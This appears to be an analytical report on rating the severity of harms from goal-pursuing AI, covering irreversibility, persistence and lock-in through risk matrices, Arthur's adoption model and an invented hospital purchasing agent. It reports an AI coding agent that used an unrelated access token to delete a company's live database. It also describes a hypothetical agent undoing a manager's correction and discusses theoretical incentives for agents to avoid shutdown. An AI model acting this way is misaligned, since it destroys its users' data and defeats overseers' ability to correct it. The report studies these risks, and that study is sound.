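# Irreversibility and lock-in in rating the severity of harm from AI that reshapes its environment

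## How harm is rated, and how AI can reshape its surroundings

Organisations that build, buy or regulate AI systems rate the harms those systems could cause to decide which to deal with first. A rating usually combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. Harms also differ in irreversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo them, and lock-in, meaning whether the situation they leave behind gets harder to leave over time. Some rating schemes count these properties as part of how bad a harm is, some list them separately, and others leave them out. The choice matters most for AI systems that work towards a goal over months, because such systems can gradually change the people, records and markets around them.

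### Sorting harms and rating them

A harm taxonomy defines kinds of harm and arranges them in groups. It gives auditors, regulators and developers a common vocabulary. It also works as a checklist, since people easily overlook a harm that has no name. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) extracted 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies and sorted them into seven domains (misinformation is one, privacy and security another) and 24 subdomains. The average document mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none mentioned them all. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) states that no agreed list of harms exists.

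These lists already include slow changes to people and markets. The repository has a subdomain for overreliance, where users come to depend on an AI system emotionally or materially, and 32% of the documents discuss it. A third of the documents discuss the loss of human agency that follows when people delegate key decisions, and 41% discuss the centralization of power in whoever owns the strongest systems. Slattery and colleagues also classify each risk by its cause, including its timing, but the timing category only records whether a risk arises before or after a system goes into use, not how long the harm lasts.

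In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) calls a harm's category and severity orthogonal, meaning that neither determines the other. In the paper's example, a privacy harm can be a draft message that the user discards or a disclosure to an outsider that nobody can take back.

The wording of a taxonomy's categories also affects which harms an assessor will notice in time. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a work on the safety of AI agents that carry out long tasks, has 11 categories of real-world harm, all defined by consequences alone. An assessor must find evidence of the consequence in the record of what the agent did, and may not infer it from a step that merely looked risky. Harm to public services, for example, counts only if a service has materially degraded, to the point of obstructing normal public access. The rule is well motivated because it keeps speculation out of the assessment.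 But an organisation can grow dependent on an agent for years without any service degrading, and under a rule like this the dependence would go unrecorded until something failed.

Risk assessment follows sorting and involves estimating how much each possible harm matters, then ranking them. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST, which is now revising the framework, says organisations should rank risks because they cannot prevent every failure and will waste scarce resources if they try. The highest risks should get the most urgent attention and the most thorough management. A rating can also determine whether a system runs at all, because NIST says that if severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic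 risk is present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk.

In this report, magnitude means how bad a harm is for those it affects and how many it affects, regardless of how long it lasts or whether anyone can undo it. Severity means how serious the harm would be if it occurred, and the dispute is over whether to consider reversibility when judging it. Many writers use the two words interchangeably. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines severity as the magnitude or intensity of negative impacts, without mentioning reversibility.

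The most common tool for combining severity with likelihood is the risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other. A typical example is the *Model matrix* (2026) from the Business Services Organisation, which supports the health service in Northern Ireland. The assessor scores consequence and likelihood from 1 to 5 each, then multiplies the two scores. The product falls into one of four grades.

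| Consequence | Rare (1) | Unlikely (2) | Possible (3) | Likely (4) | Almost certain (5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic (5) | 5 moderate | 10 high | 15 extreme | 20 extreme | 25 extreme |
| Major (4) | 4 moderate | 8 high | 12 high | 16 extreme | 20 extreme |
| Moderate (3) | 3 low | 6 moderate | 9 high | 12 high | 15 extreme |
| Minor (2) | 2 low | 4 moderate | 6 moderate | 8 high | 10 high |
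| Negligible (1) | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 moderate | 5 moderate |

Suppose a hospital's managers worry that a computer failure will interrupt one of its services. Under the matrix's descriptions, an interruption of more than a day is moderate (3). If the managers think one might happen occasionally, its likelihood is "possible" (3), and the score is 3 × 3 = 9. An interruption of more than a week is major (4), but they do not expect one, so its likelihood is "unlikely" (2) and the score is 4 × 2 = 8. Both risks are high, but the shorter, likelier interruption ranks just above the longer one.

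Some matrices use a look-up table instead of multiplication. Slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, on the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E show a table in which the assessor looks up a risk level from a severity label and a probability label. A hazard coded 3D, for example, has marginal severity and remote probability, which the table rates as medium risk. A look-up table avoids multiplying ranks as if they were numbers, which has known defects, but with either method the assessor reduces everything about a harm to one severity rank and one probability rank.

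Some boxes in the health-service matrix refer to permanence. Permanent loss of a service or facility is rated catastrophic, as are irreversible health effects. But ratings in the finance row are based mainly on the share of the budget lost and the size of any legal claims, so a loss that the hospital can recover next year gets the same rating as an equal loss that it can never recover.

### AI that changes the conditions it works under

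Matrices suit events such as a fire, a fall or a data breach. They are harder to apply to a change that builds up from thousands of small acts, none of which would merit an entry of its own. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) wrote about AI systems that could produce such changes. They wanted their own research community, which studies fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in computing, to anticipate these harms before the systems became widespread.

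They do not treat agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics, and the more of these a system has, particularly in combination, the more agentic it is:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
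- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time, or it makes predictions over a long horizon.

They illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the notes. A more agentic system does all of this once given a topic, so the person no longer chooses which papers to include. A factory robot is an example of autonomy without agency. It runs for long periods with no operator, but it stays inside the factory and affects only the product it makes.

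A persistent optimizer is an AI system that keeps pursuing an objective over many steps and adjusts its actions to what happens, so it combines goal-directedness with some form of long-term planning. Environment-shaping AI is AI whose actions change the conditions, including people, markets and infrastructure, under which it and others later act. A system can be one without being the other. A chess program, for example, is a persistent optimizer but changes nothing beyond the board. Conversely, Chan and colleagues note that even a simple predictive algorithm may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them if its training rewards the wrong thing.

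A later work, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), argues that the complexity of an agent's goals matters more than how far ahead it plans. That may be right for measuring capability, but for harms that accumulate, how long the agent keeps doing a task seems to matter more. Reordering surgical gloves is a simple goal, but if an agent does it for two years, that is long enough for the staff to forget how.

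Chan and colleagues describe two kinds of resulting harm. Systemic harms pervade a society, and delayed harms take time to appear after their cause. Systems that make only low-stakes decisions can cause both, because actions that may each look inconsequential can together have outcomes that are "destructive, long-lasting, and hard to fix". Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. Although a single suggested rent harms hardly anyone, many suggestions from the same source can move a market. They make these claims cautiously, and say the evidence is mixed on many of the supposed effects of social media, another of their examples.

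Chan and colleagues also describe two ways in which people could lose the power to govern themselves collectively. Separate groups may each hand more functions to AI systems because doing so benefits them, and humans in general may lose power as a result. This can happen even if no group is careless, since the risk may be too small for any one of them to worry about. Alternatively, power may become concentrated among the people who build and own the systems. Chan and colleagues stress that neither outcome is inevitable and that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from humans.

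Most of this reasoning is based on incentives, and few measurements support it. Measurement is difficult because auditors normally examine systems that are already in use, so a thorough audit before wide deployment is hard. Small trials and simulations can reveal a problem, but a trial that finds no harm does not show that a system is safe.

In 2023 they listed running a business among the tasks still out of reach for such systems. That has changed. Anthropic reported that in the second phase of Project Vend, an experiment in which an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices, Claudius was trading in San Francisco, New York and London and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, although it could not yet reliably make a profit on the most popular items. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project grew from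 one vending machine into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Agents still struggle to stay committed to a long-term goal. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists drifting goals, distractions and accumulated errors among the causes. But an agent can reshape its surroundings without a long-term plan if someone keeps giving it the same objective every day.

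Data on what agents do in practice are mostly about single steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls, each one use of an outside tool such as an email program or a database. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, typically an email to a customer, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human somewhere in the loop. These figures are reassuring about the risk of one disastrous act, but they have little bearing on harm that builds up slowly, because Anthropic had to analyse the calls in isolation and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

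### An invented example: the purchasing agent

In this invented case, a hospital network uses an AI agent to buy supplies such as gloves, syringes, dressings and cleaning fluid. The network instructs the agent to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost. The agent does this well for two years, by the usual measures.

In the first months the agent finds that the hospitals describe the same item in different ways, which slows its ordering. It moves the records into its own format, and errors fall. Staff who used to place orders check its work for a while, find little to correct, and stop. When buyers leave, the network does not replace them, and by the second year nobody places an order without the agent. Meanwhile one supplier's prices and delivery data fit the agent's format best. Deliveries from that supplier arrive on time more often, so the agent orders more from it, until nearly everything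 comes from there.

The case is close to current practice. *Healthcare Supply Chain Leaders Must Transition to Self-Managing AI Inventory Rooms* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner advises hospitals to replace manual stock counts with ceiling cameras and predictive software that places orders with minimal human involvement. Because this is advice to buyers, it does not show how many hospitals have followed it.

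The agent has all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics to some degree. The network told it what to achieve and left the method open. Its orders go out without a person signing off on them. It has a measurable objective, and it uses what it learned from last month's deliveries to decide what to order this month. Each change it made was a reasonable way to fill shelves cheaply, so it could become entrenched without any wish to be.

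An assessor who took the steps one at a time would rate each as negligible on the health-service matrix, where a negligible consequence cannot score above 5 even when it is almost certain. Converting the records, leaving a buyer's post empty and moving an order to a more punctual supplier raised no costs and stopped no service. Each step also looks reversible, because on the day it happened a manager could have restored the old records from a backup, hired a buyer or phoned a different supplier. NIST warns that some risks are latent at first and grow as a system adapts, so an early measurement may differ from a later one, but a later assessor still has to decide which ratings to enter.

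Suppose this assessor, at the end of the second year, is considering two possible harms. In one, a fault in the agent's price comparison makes the network overpay by 0.4% of its budget over the coming year. In the other, the supplier notices that the network can no longer buy from anyone else and raises its prices, which also costs the network 0.4% of its budget over that year. A loss of that size is moderate (3) in the finance row. The assessor rates each harm as possible (3), so both score 9, which is high. If the first happens, a technician corrects the fault and the network claims the money back. If the second happens, the network has no purchasing staff, no records that a person can easily use and no other supplier ready to step in. Should the two harms get different ratings, given that the network can undo only the first?

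## What makes a harm irreversible, persistent or locked in

With enough money and a year or two, the hospital network could reverse the supplier's price rise by hiring buyers, rebuilding the records and bringing in other suppliers. Its managers would probably still call the rise irreversible, but they must mean something narrower, perhaps that they cannot do all this within their budget or before the next contract starts.

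Writers often leave such details out. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the scientific literature on environmental change caused by humans. Of the 91 articles that made substantial use of irreversibility or reversibility, 74.7% gave no explicit definition.

### Restored to what, by whom and by when

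Part of the trouble is that "irreversible" has several technical meanings. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and considers what each applies to and whether it only describes or also partly evaluates. In thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, almost every real process is irreversible, such as milk mixing into coffee, and the term carries no judgement. In economics, an investment is irreversible if it is a sunk cost, money the investor cannot get back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives advertising as an example, and adds that even buying office equipment is partly irreversible because it resells for much less than it cost. By that test, the hospital network's spending on converting its records is irreversible, although it harmed nobody.

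Buhr and colleagues argue that "irreversible", as used in environmental research, has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. An assessor who calls a harm "irreversible" may mean that nobody can undo it or that it is very bad. In the second case, if the severity score already covers how bad the harm is, the rating counts the same judgement twice.

For rating harms, reversibility can be defined more exactly as the degree to which a stated actor can restore those affected to their earlier situation, or an equivalent one, at a stated cost and in a stated time. Calling a harm irreversible without further detail leaves five things unspecified: what has to be restored, which baseline counts as restored, who does the restoring, how much they can spend and how long they have.

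Whether a change is irreversible depends on who is trying to undo it, because people have different powers. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, argue that a change is only ever irreversible for some party. For example, a government can repeal a new law that a citizen cannot. They call a change locally irreversible if some group cannot undo it, and universally irreversible if humanity as a whole cannot, as when the last speaker of a language dies. Large-scale deforestation may be irreversible for people living nearby but reversible for a coordinated international effort.

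Pols and Romijn set three conditions for a change to be irreversible for a party. Its effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer, the party cannot get the means to undo them, and the change destroys something the party has reason to consider irreplaceable or creates something without a functional equivalent. Because duration is measured against the party's lifetime, a 99-year land lease can be irreversible for a smallholder in Tanzania but not for the country. The test is demanding enough to exclude a harm that someone cannot end for twenty years, even though an assessor would surely want to know about such a harm.

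Degrees of irreversibility are more useful here than a yes or no. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end. A case's position depends on how long the impacts last, how much it costs to revoke the action, and how well something else can substitute for what was lost. The cost of revoking an action changes with time. For the hospital network, it was low in the first month, but two years later the network would have to recruit and train people before they could start on the records.

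Restoration also takes more effort as it nears completion. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, compares this to cleaning flour off a floor: most of it is easy to remove, but the last particle is almost impossible to find. The chance of complete reversal is therefore a poor measure of reversibility, and estimating the effort needed to recover, say, nine-tenths of what was lost would be more informative.

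Whether a harm counts as irreversible can depend on how much time is allowed for recovery. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, both about recovery through natural processes. In the panel's fifth assessment report, a changed state was irreversible if recovery took substantially longer than the change itself. In the sixth, it is irreversible if recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest", which the user has to choose.

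The baseline is what an assessor compares the outcome with. It can be the situation just before the harm or the situation that would have developed without it. If glove prices were rising everywhere, returning the hospital network to last year's prices would do more than undo the effect of the supplier's behaviour. Pols and Romijn describe a related case in which the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and only killing the tigers would save them. An irreversible loss follows either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer either course.

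### The objection that nothing can be undone

Sunstein accepts that, strictly speaking, every event is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working cannot get that working time back. Irreversibility in this sense cannot help anyone rank harms, because it applies to all of them.

Pols and Romijn argue that a meaningful definition of "irreversible" has to include some changes and exclude others. They therefore reject both the claim that every change is irreversible and the claim that none is. The second claim assumes unlimited time, energy and resources, with which people could in principle undo the effects of any change, and even the Greenland ice sheet could form again.

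The objection is right about events, but restoration concerns people's situation afterwards. The hospital network's overpayment can't be erased from the past, but a refund with interest can leave the network about as well off as if it had never overpaid. Sunstein traces the puzzle to how acts are described, since any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough, as exactly what happened at exactly that time.

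How narrowly to describe a loss depends on what people valued in the thing they lost. Verbruggen distinguishes a thing's strict identity from its functional performance. When a box of gloves burns, another box will do because nobody valued those particular gloves. Pols and Romijn's contrasting example is the Eiffel Tower, since a rebuilt tower would not replace the original for people who value it for itself. Reversibility therefore depends partly on the people affected, and an assessor may have to ask them what they valued.

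The objection is partly right, because the network's staff spend hours claiming the refund and cannot get those hours back. The simplest treatment is probably to list the lost hours as a separate harm with its own magnitude. Otherwise every harm would count as partly irreversible, even those that people fix quickly.

### Restoration and compensation

Technical restoration means that the damaged thing works again, as when an engineer recovers all the data lost in an accident. Practical restoration also requires undoing the consequences, so that the people who relied on the thing are where they would have been without the damage. Compensation gives people something else of value in return for what they lost. Pols and Romijn illustrate the difference between a substitute and compensation with a lost glass of water. A loaf of bread may compensate the person who lost the water, but it isn't a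 substitute because it doesn't relieve thirst.

Payment can reverse a purely financial loss because it returns what was lost, but it can only compensate a patient who missed an operation. Sunstein observes that people do not value a friendship, a child or an endangered species in the way they value money, so a large payment does not make such a loss reversible. An organisation that counted insurance cover as reversibility would have to rate a fatal accident with a generous payout as easy to reverse.

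### The PocketOS deletion

A widely reported accident in April 2026 shows why these distinctions matter. An AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as 24 April.

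Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while they were still going on. According to Crane, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it allowed deletions. Railway's system required no confirmation, and deleting the volume also deleted the backups stored with it. The latest copy that Crane could recover was three months old.

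When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it called deleting a volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) used the phrase as a heading.

The description was accurate for PocketOS the next day, a Saturday. When people arrived to collect vehicles, the rental firms had no record of them. Three months of reservations and new customer accounts were missing. Crane put the old copy back into service and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

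Railway restored the data on Sunday. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026), reporting for ABC News, quotes Crane's announcement that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes" after finding out. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, even for customers who have set up no backups themselves, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

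By Railway's account, the technical restoration was complete, but it did not undo all the practical harm. The rental firms had already worked a Saturday morning without records, and nobody could give them or Crane those hours back. Crane had contacted lawyers, but while a settlement could pay for the extra work, it could not get customers their cars on time.

Whether the deletion counts as reversible depends on how an assessor fills in the five missing details:

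| Detail | Reversible if the answer is | Irreversible if the answer is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has to come back | The database | Saturday's lost working hours |
| Baseline | The records as they stood on Friday | The weekend as it would have gone without the deletion |
| Who restores it | Railway, from its offsite copies | PocketOS, from a copy three months old |
| Cost allowed | Railway's half-hour of restoration work | Only what PocketOS could do alone |
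| Time allowed | Until Sunday | Until the rental desks opened on Saturday |

The IPCC's two definitions are about natural recovery, but similar rules can be applied to the deletion, with different results. The deletion took nine seconds and the recovery well over a day, thousands of times as long, so it would be irreversible under a rule like the older definition, which compares recovery time with the time the damage took. A rule like the newer one compares recovery time with the period that matters to the person affected, so the deletion would be irreversible for someone collecting a car on Saturday but reversible for someone preparing the annual accounts.

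Whether a harm is rated irreversible can depend on who is asked to reverse it. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether any copy survived, and an employee answered that a deletion made this way was immediate and permanent. It is unclear whether Railway had a disaster backup of that customer's data, but PocketOS got all of its data back. One difference is that Railway's chief executive took up the PocketOS case, after a public post that eventually drew more than 6.8 million views. An assessor who had asked the support desk would, in good faith, have rated the PocketOS deletion irreversible.

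Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion made by this route, as it already did for deletions from its dashboard. The same command from the same agent would now be easy to undo. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on its surroundings as well as the action itself, and a rating can go out of date when either changes.

### Persistence and permanence

Persistence is how long a harm lasts if nobody acts to end it. It does not determine how reversible the harm is. A wrong default in purchasing software can make a hospital overpay for gloves year after year, yet anyone who notices can correct it in a minute. A common cold, by contrast, has no cure but goes away within a week or two.

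"Permanent" adds a further complication, which doctors have had to consider because of organ donation. Surgeons sometimes remove organs soon after the heart has stopped, when resuscitation might still have worked. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation* describes a distinction drawn by the neurologist James Bernat. The loss of a function is irreversible if no known technology can restore it. It is permanent if the function will not return, either by itself or through treatment, because the doctors have decided not to attempt resuscitation. Every irreversible loss is permanent, but some permanent losses could have been reversed.

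Critics of organ donation after cardiocirculatory death object to treating "permanent" and "irreversible" as the same. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* repeats an example from the philosopher Don Marquis. Joe's heart stops, and Fred, a doctor standing beside him, refuses to resuscitate him because Joe is a rival. The loss is permanent, but resuscitation would have worked. Calling the loss irreversible would make Fred's refusal look like an inability.

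A company that could repair a harm but does not intend to pay for it might list the harm in its risk register as irreversible, which wrongly implies that nothing can be done, or as reversible, which wrongly implies that somebody will repair it. It would be better to record separately whether anyone can undo the harm and whether anyone has the means and the motive to do so.

Whether a harm is judged irreversible also depends on the available technology. *Brain death debates* calls a loss absolutely irreversible if no present or future intervention could reverse it, and relatively irreversible if nobody can reverse it in one context but someone might in another. For example, mechanical ventilation can now keep a patient breathing after the brainstem has stopped controlling respiration. Most claims of irreversibility in risk assessments are presumably relative, because few assessors can say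 what will be possible in thirty years.

### Lock-in

A state is locked in when it maintains itself, so that it becomes harder to leave over time even when a better alternative exists. For example, when most hospitals use the same ordering system, the next hospital has a reason to choose it too. A harm can also persist without being locked in, like a pothole that lasts until someone fills it but that nobody has a reason to keep.

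The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, considers two technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once. There are two equally common types of buyer. Type R naturally prefers A and type S naturally prefers B. A buyer's payoff is a basic value plus a bonus for each earlier adopter:

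| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Natural preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B | a_R is greater than b_R |
| S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B | b_S is greater than a_S |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of buyers who have already chosen A and B, and r and s are the bonuses per earlier adopter. Economists call it increasing returns when both bonuses are positive. An S buyer chooses A instead of B once A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. An R buyer chooses B instead of A once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r.

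Suppose the buyers are hospitals choosing between two ordering systems. An R hospital gets a basic value of 10 from A and 5 from B, an S hospital gets 5 from A and 10 from B, and every earlier adopter adds 2. The threshold is then 5/2 = 2.5, so a lead of three is enough to win over even the hospitals that would naturally prefer the other system. One possible order of arrival goes like this:

| Hospital | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
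| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | R | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
| 6 | S | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |
| 7 | S | 15 | 12 | A | 5 |

Hospital 6 would have preferred B if the two systems had been equally popular, but by then A has four users and B has one, so it and every later hospital choose A, whatever their type. If hospitals 4 to 7 had all been type S, B would have led by three, and the next R hospital would have chosen B by 15 to 14.

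The two systems are mirror images of each other, so chance decides which one wins. Until one of them leads by three, A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as a random walk between absorbing barriers, like the fortunes of a gambler who plays until one side is ruined. In the hospital example, each system starts with a one-half chance of winning. If the first hospital is type R, A's chance rises to two-thirds, and if the second is too, it rises to five-sixths. Later arrivals cannot correct this early luck, because after lock-in they all choose the same system. If each adoption instead made a system less attractive, for example through crowding, the barriers would reflect the walk back towards the middle and early luck would lose its influence.

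Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily change such an outcome. The payment needed to change a hospital's choice grows as more hospitals choose A. A payment of slightly more than 1 would have persuaded hospital 6 to choose B, but if everyone keeps choosing A, a type S hospital that arrives twenty places later would need slightly more than 41.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, and B is worth 4 plus 3 for each earlier adopter. The first buyer chooses A, and so does every later buyer. The eleventh buyer gets 20 from A, but would have got 34 from B if the first ten had chosen it. No buyer made a mistake, and none can improve matters alone, because B is still worth only 4 when it has no users.

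These results depend on the hospital example's assumptions that buyers look only at past adoptions and that nobody owns either technology. In a real market, the owner of a promising system could attract early buyers with low prices until it caught up. But Arthur notes that lock-in can become more likely if buyers try to predict what later buyers will choose.

### The keyboard dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is a well-known example of lock-in. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that this layout, which dates from the 1870s, had outlasted the mechanical problems that shaped it, such as jamming typebars. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew how to use them. Retraining a typist was expensive, so offices kept the layout. David cited US Navy trials as evidence that a better layout was available. In those trials,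 retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, which dates from the 1930s, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reply that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. They criticise the Navy trials as poorly controlled and point out that August Dvorak, who had a financial interest in the layout, was probably involved in them. The ergonomic studies they cite found average typing speeds only 2.3% to 6.2% higher on Dvorak than on QWERTY. A gain that small may not justify retraining, in which case it is sensible to stay with QWERTY. They later argued that an outcome is a market failure of the relevant kind only if people could feasibly have recognised and reached a better one.

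Their reply seriously weakens QWERTY as an example of the market choosing badly. It does less to weaken the idea that a standard can maintain itself, since QWERTY has outlived the typewriter. A claim that lock-in has caused harm needs evidence both that leaving is getting harder and that the people who stay are worse off than they would be under an alternative actually available to them. In the hospital example, leaving the supplier becomes harder throughout the second year, which exposes the network to harm, but the network loses money only when the supplier raises its prices.

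Lock-in does not imply irreversibility either. In September 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single day. No driver could safely have switched alone, so each was locked in, but the government could switch everyone together.

### Hard cases

Distinguishing these notions matters most when they conflict. Losing a wisdom tooth, Sunstein's example, is permanent but too trivial to call for special precautions. A dangerous infection is very serious but curable, although it becomes irreversible if treatment comes too late. The last two rows of the table show the hospital network's two harms, which cost the same and scored 9 each.

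| Case | Magnitude | Reversibility | Persistence | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial but permanent: a lost wisdom tooth | Very low | None for the tooth itself | Lifelong | No |
| Grave but curable: an infection that kills without antibiotics | Very high for the patient | High, but only for the first days | Until death | No |
| Long-lasting yet easily ended: a wrong default in purchasing software | Low | High: anyone with access can correct it | Indefinite | No, unless other systems come to depend on it |
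| Reversible in principle, but nobody has the incentive: pollution from a bankrupt company's mine | High for people nearby | High for a government willing to pay, low for the residents | Decades or more | Not necessarily, as the cost of cleaning up may stay the same |
| The hospital network overpays because of a software fault | Moderate | High: a technician fixes the fault and the network claims a refund | Until someone notices | No |
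| The supplier raises its prices because the network cannot leave | Moderate | Low for the network within a year, higher over several years | As long as the dependence lasts | Yes |

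## How a persistent optimizer makes its effects hard to undo

The hospital network came to depend on one supplier without anyone deciding that it should or telling the agent to bring that about. The dependence grew because other systems came to rely on the agent's work, the alternatives deteriorated, and the agent's past orders supplied the data for its later ones. The agent also kept correcting anything that raised costs, which could include a manager's attempt to change course. Only a system that pursues a goal will work against attempts to reverse what it has done. The other causes don't require a goal, since any widely used tool can become something others rely on and displace its alternatives, and even a simple fixed rule can end up acting on its own results.

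### Dependence and disuse

When the agent converts the stock records to its own format, the accounting software has to read that format, and later the audit reports and the pharmacy's reordering system have to use it too. Each connection is useful, but anyone who restores the old format will break all of them unless they also change the systems that depend on it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reproduces this problem on a small scale. In one test, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A merging procedure removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file as it was. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added later. The database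 then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check that only compares the result with the starting state would report a perfect recovery. Waghmare and Sufi built these tests to expose the problem, so the tests do not show how often it occurs.

Other work can come to depend in the same way on a spreadsheet that a department has used for fifteen years. This may happen faster with an agent, particularly if it can write the connecting software itself.

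Skills and business relationships lapse when they aren't used, which makes reversal harder even if the software doesn't change. Buyers who no longer place orders forget which suppliers are reliable, and a supplier that receives no orders may close the account. This can happen without the software pursuing a goal, too, just as people stopped memorising phone numbers once their phones stored them.

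There is some evidence that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, are growing more reliant on it. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. These figures don't measure whether users could still do the work without it, which an assessor of lock-in would need to know.

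### Outputs that become inputs

An agent that buys nearly everything from one supplier also collects nearly all its data from that supplier. Suppose two suppliers, A and B, each deliver on time nine times out of ten, and the agent tries each once, then always orders from the one with the better record. If A's first delivery is on time and B's is late, A's record stands at 100% and B's at 0%. A's record can never fall to 0%, so B never gets another order or a chance to improve its record. The probability that one late delivery permanently shuts out either supplier is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. Early luck decides the outcome, as in Arthur's model, but with only one buyer.

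A better optimizer would account for how little data it had on B and occasionally place a trial order. Goal pursuit can therefore weaken this mechanism as well as strengthen it. The same loop can involve people, if a system learns from preferences it has helped to form.

### Correcting the correction

Suppose a manager, worried about relying on one supplier, moves a tenth of the glove orders elsewhere. An AI purchasing agent instructed to minimise cost would detect that gloves now cost more and, if it had the authority, move the orders back the following week. It may not distinguish the manager's deliberate correction from a pricing mistake. It can reverse the correction without any awareness of the manager, just as a thermostat turns up the heating when someone opens a window.

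An agent might also resist attempts to change or stop it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, point out that an agent cannot earn its reward once it is shut down, which gives it an incentive to avoid shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a formal agent that develops an incentive to preserve its own reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, even though no one built that incentive in.

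This resistance is not inevitable in theory. The same work proves that a version of its agent is corrigible, meaning it accepts correction, in a broad range of model universes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that every goal of a certain basic type, in which the agent does not value keeping the goal for its own sake, has a corrigible counterpart. These proofs are about idealised agents and do not establish whether developers can train such goals into a real system.

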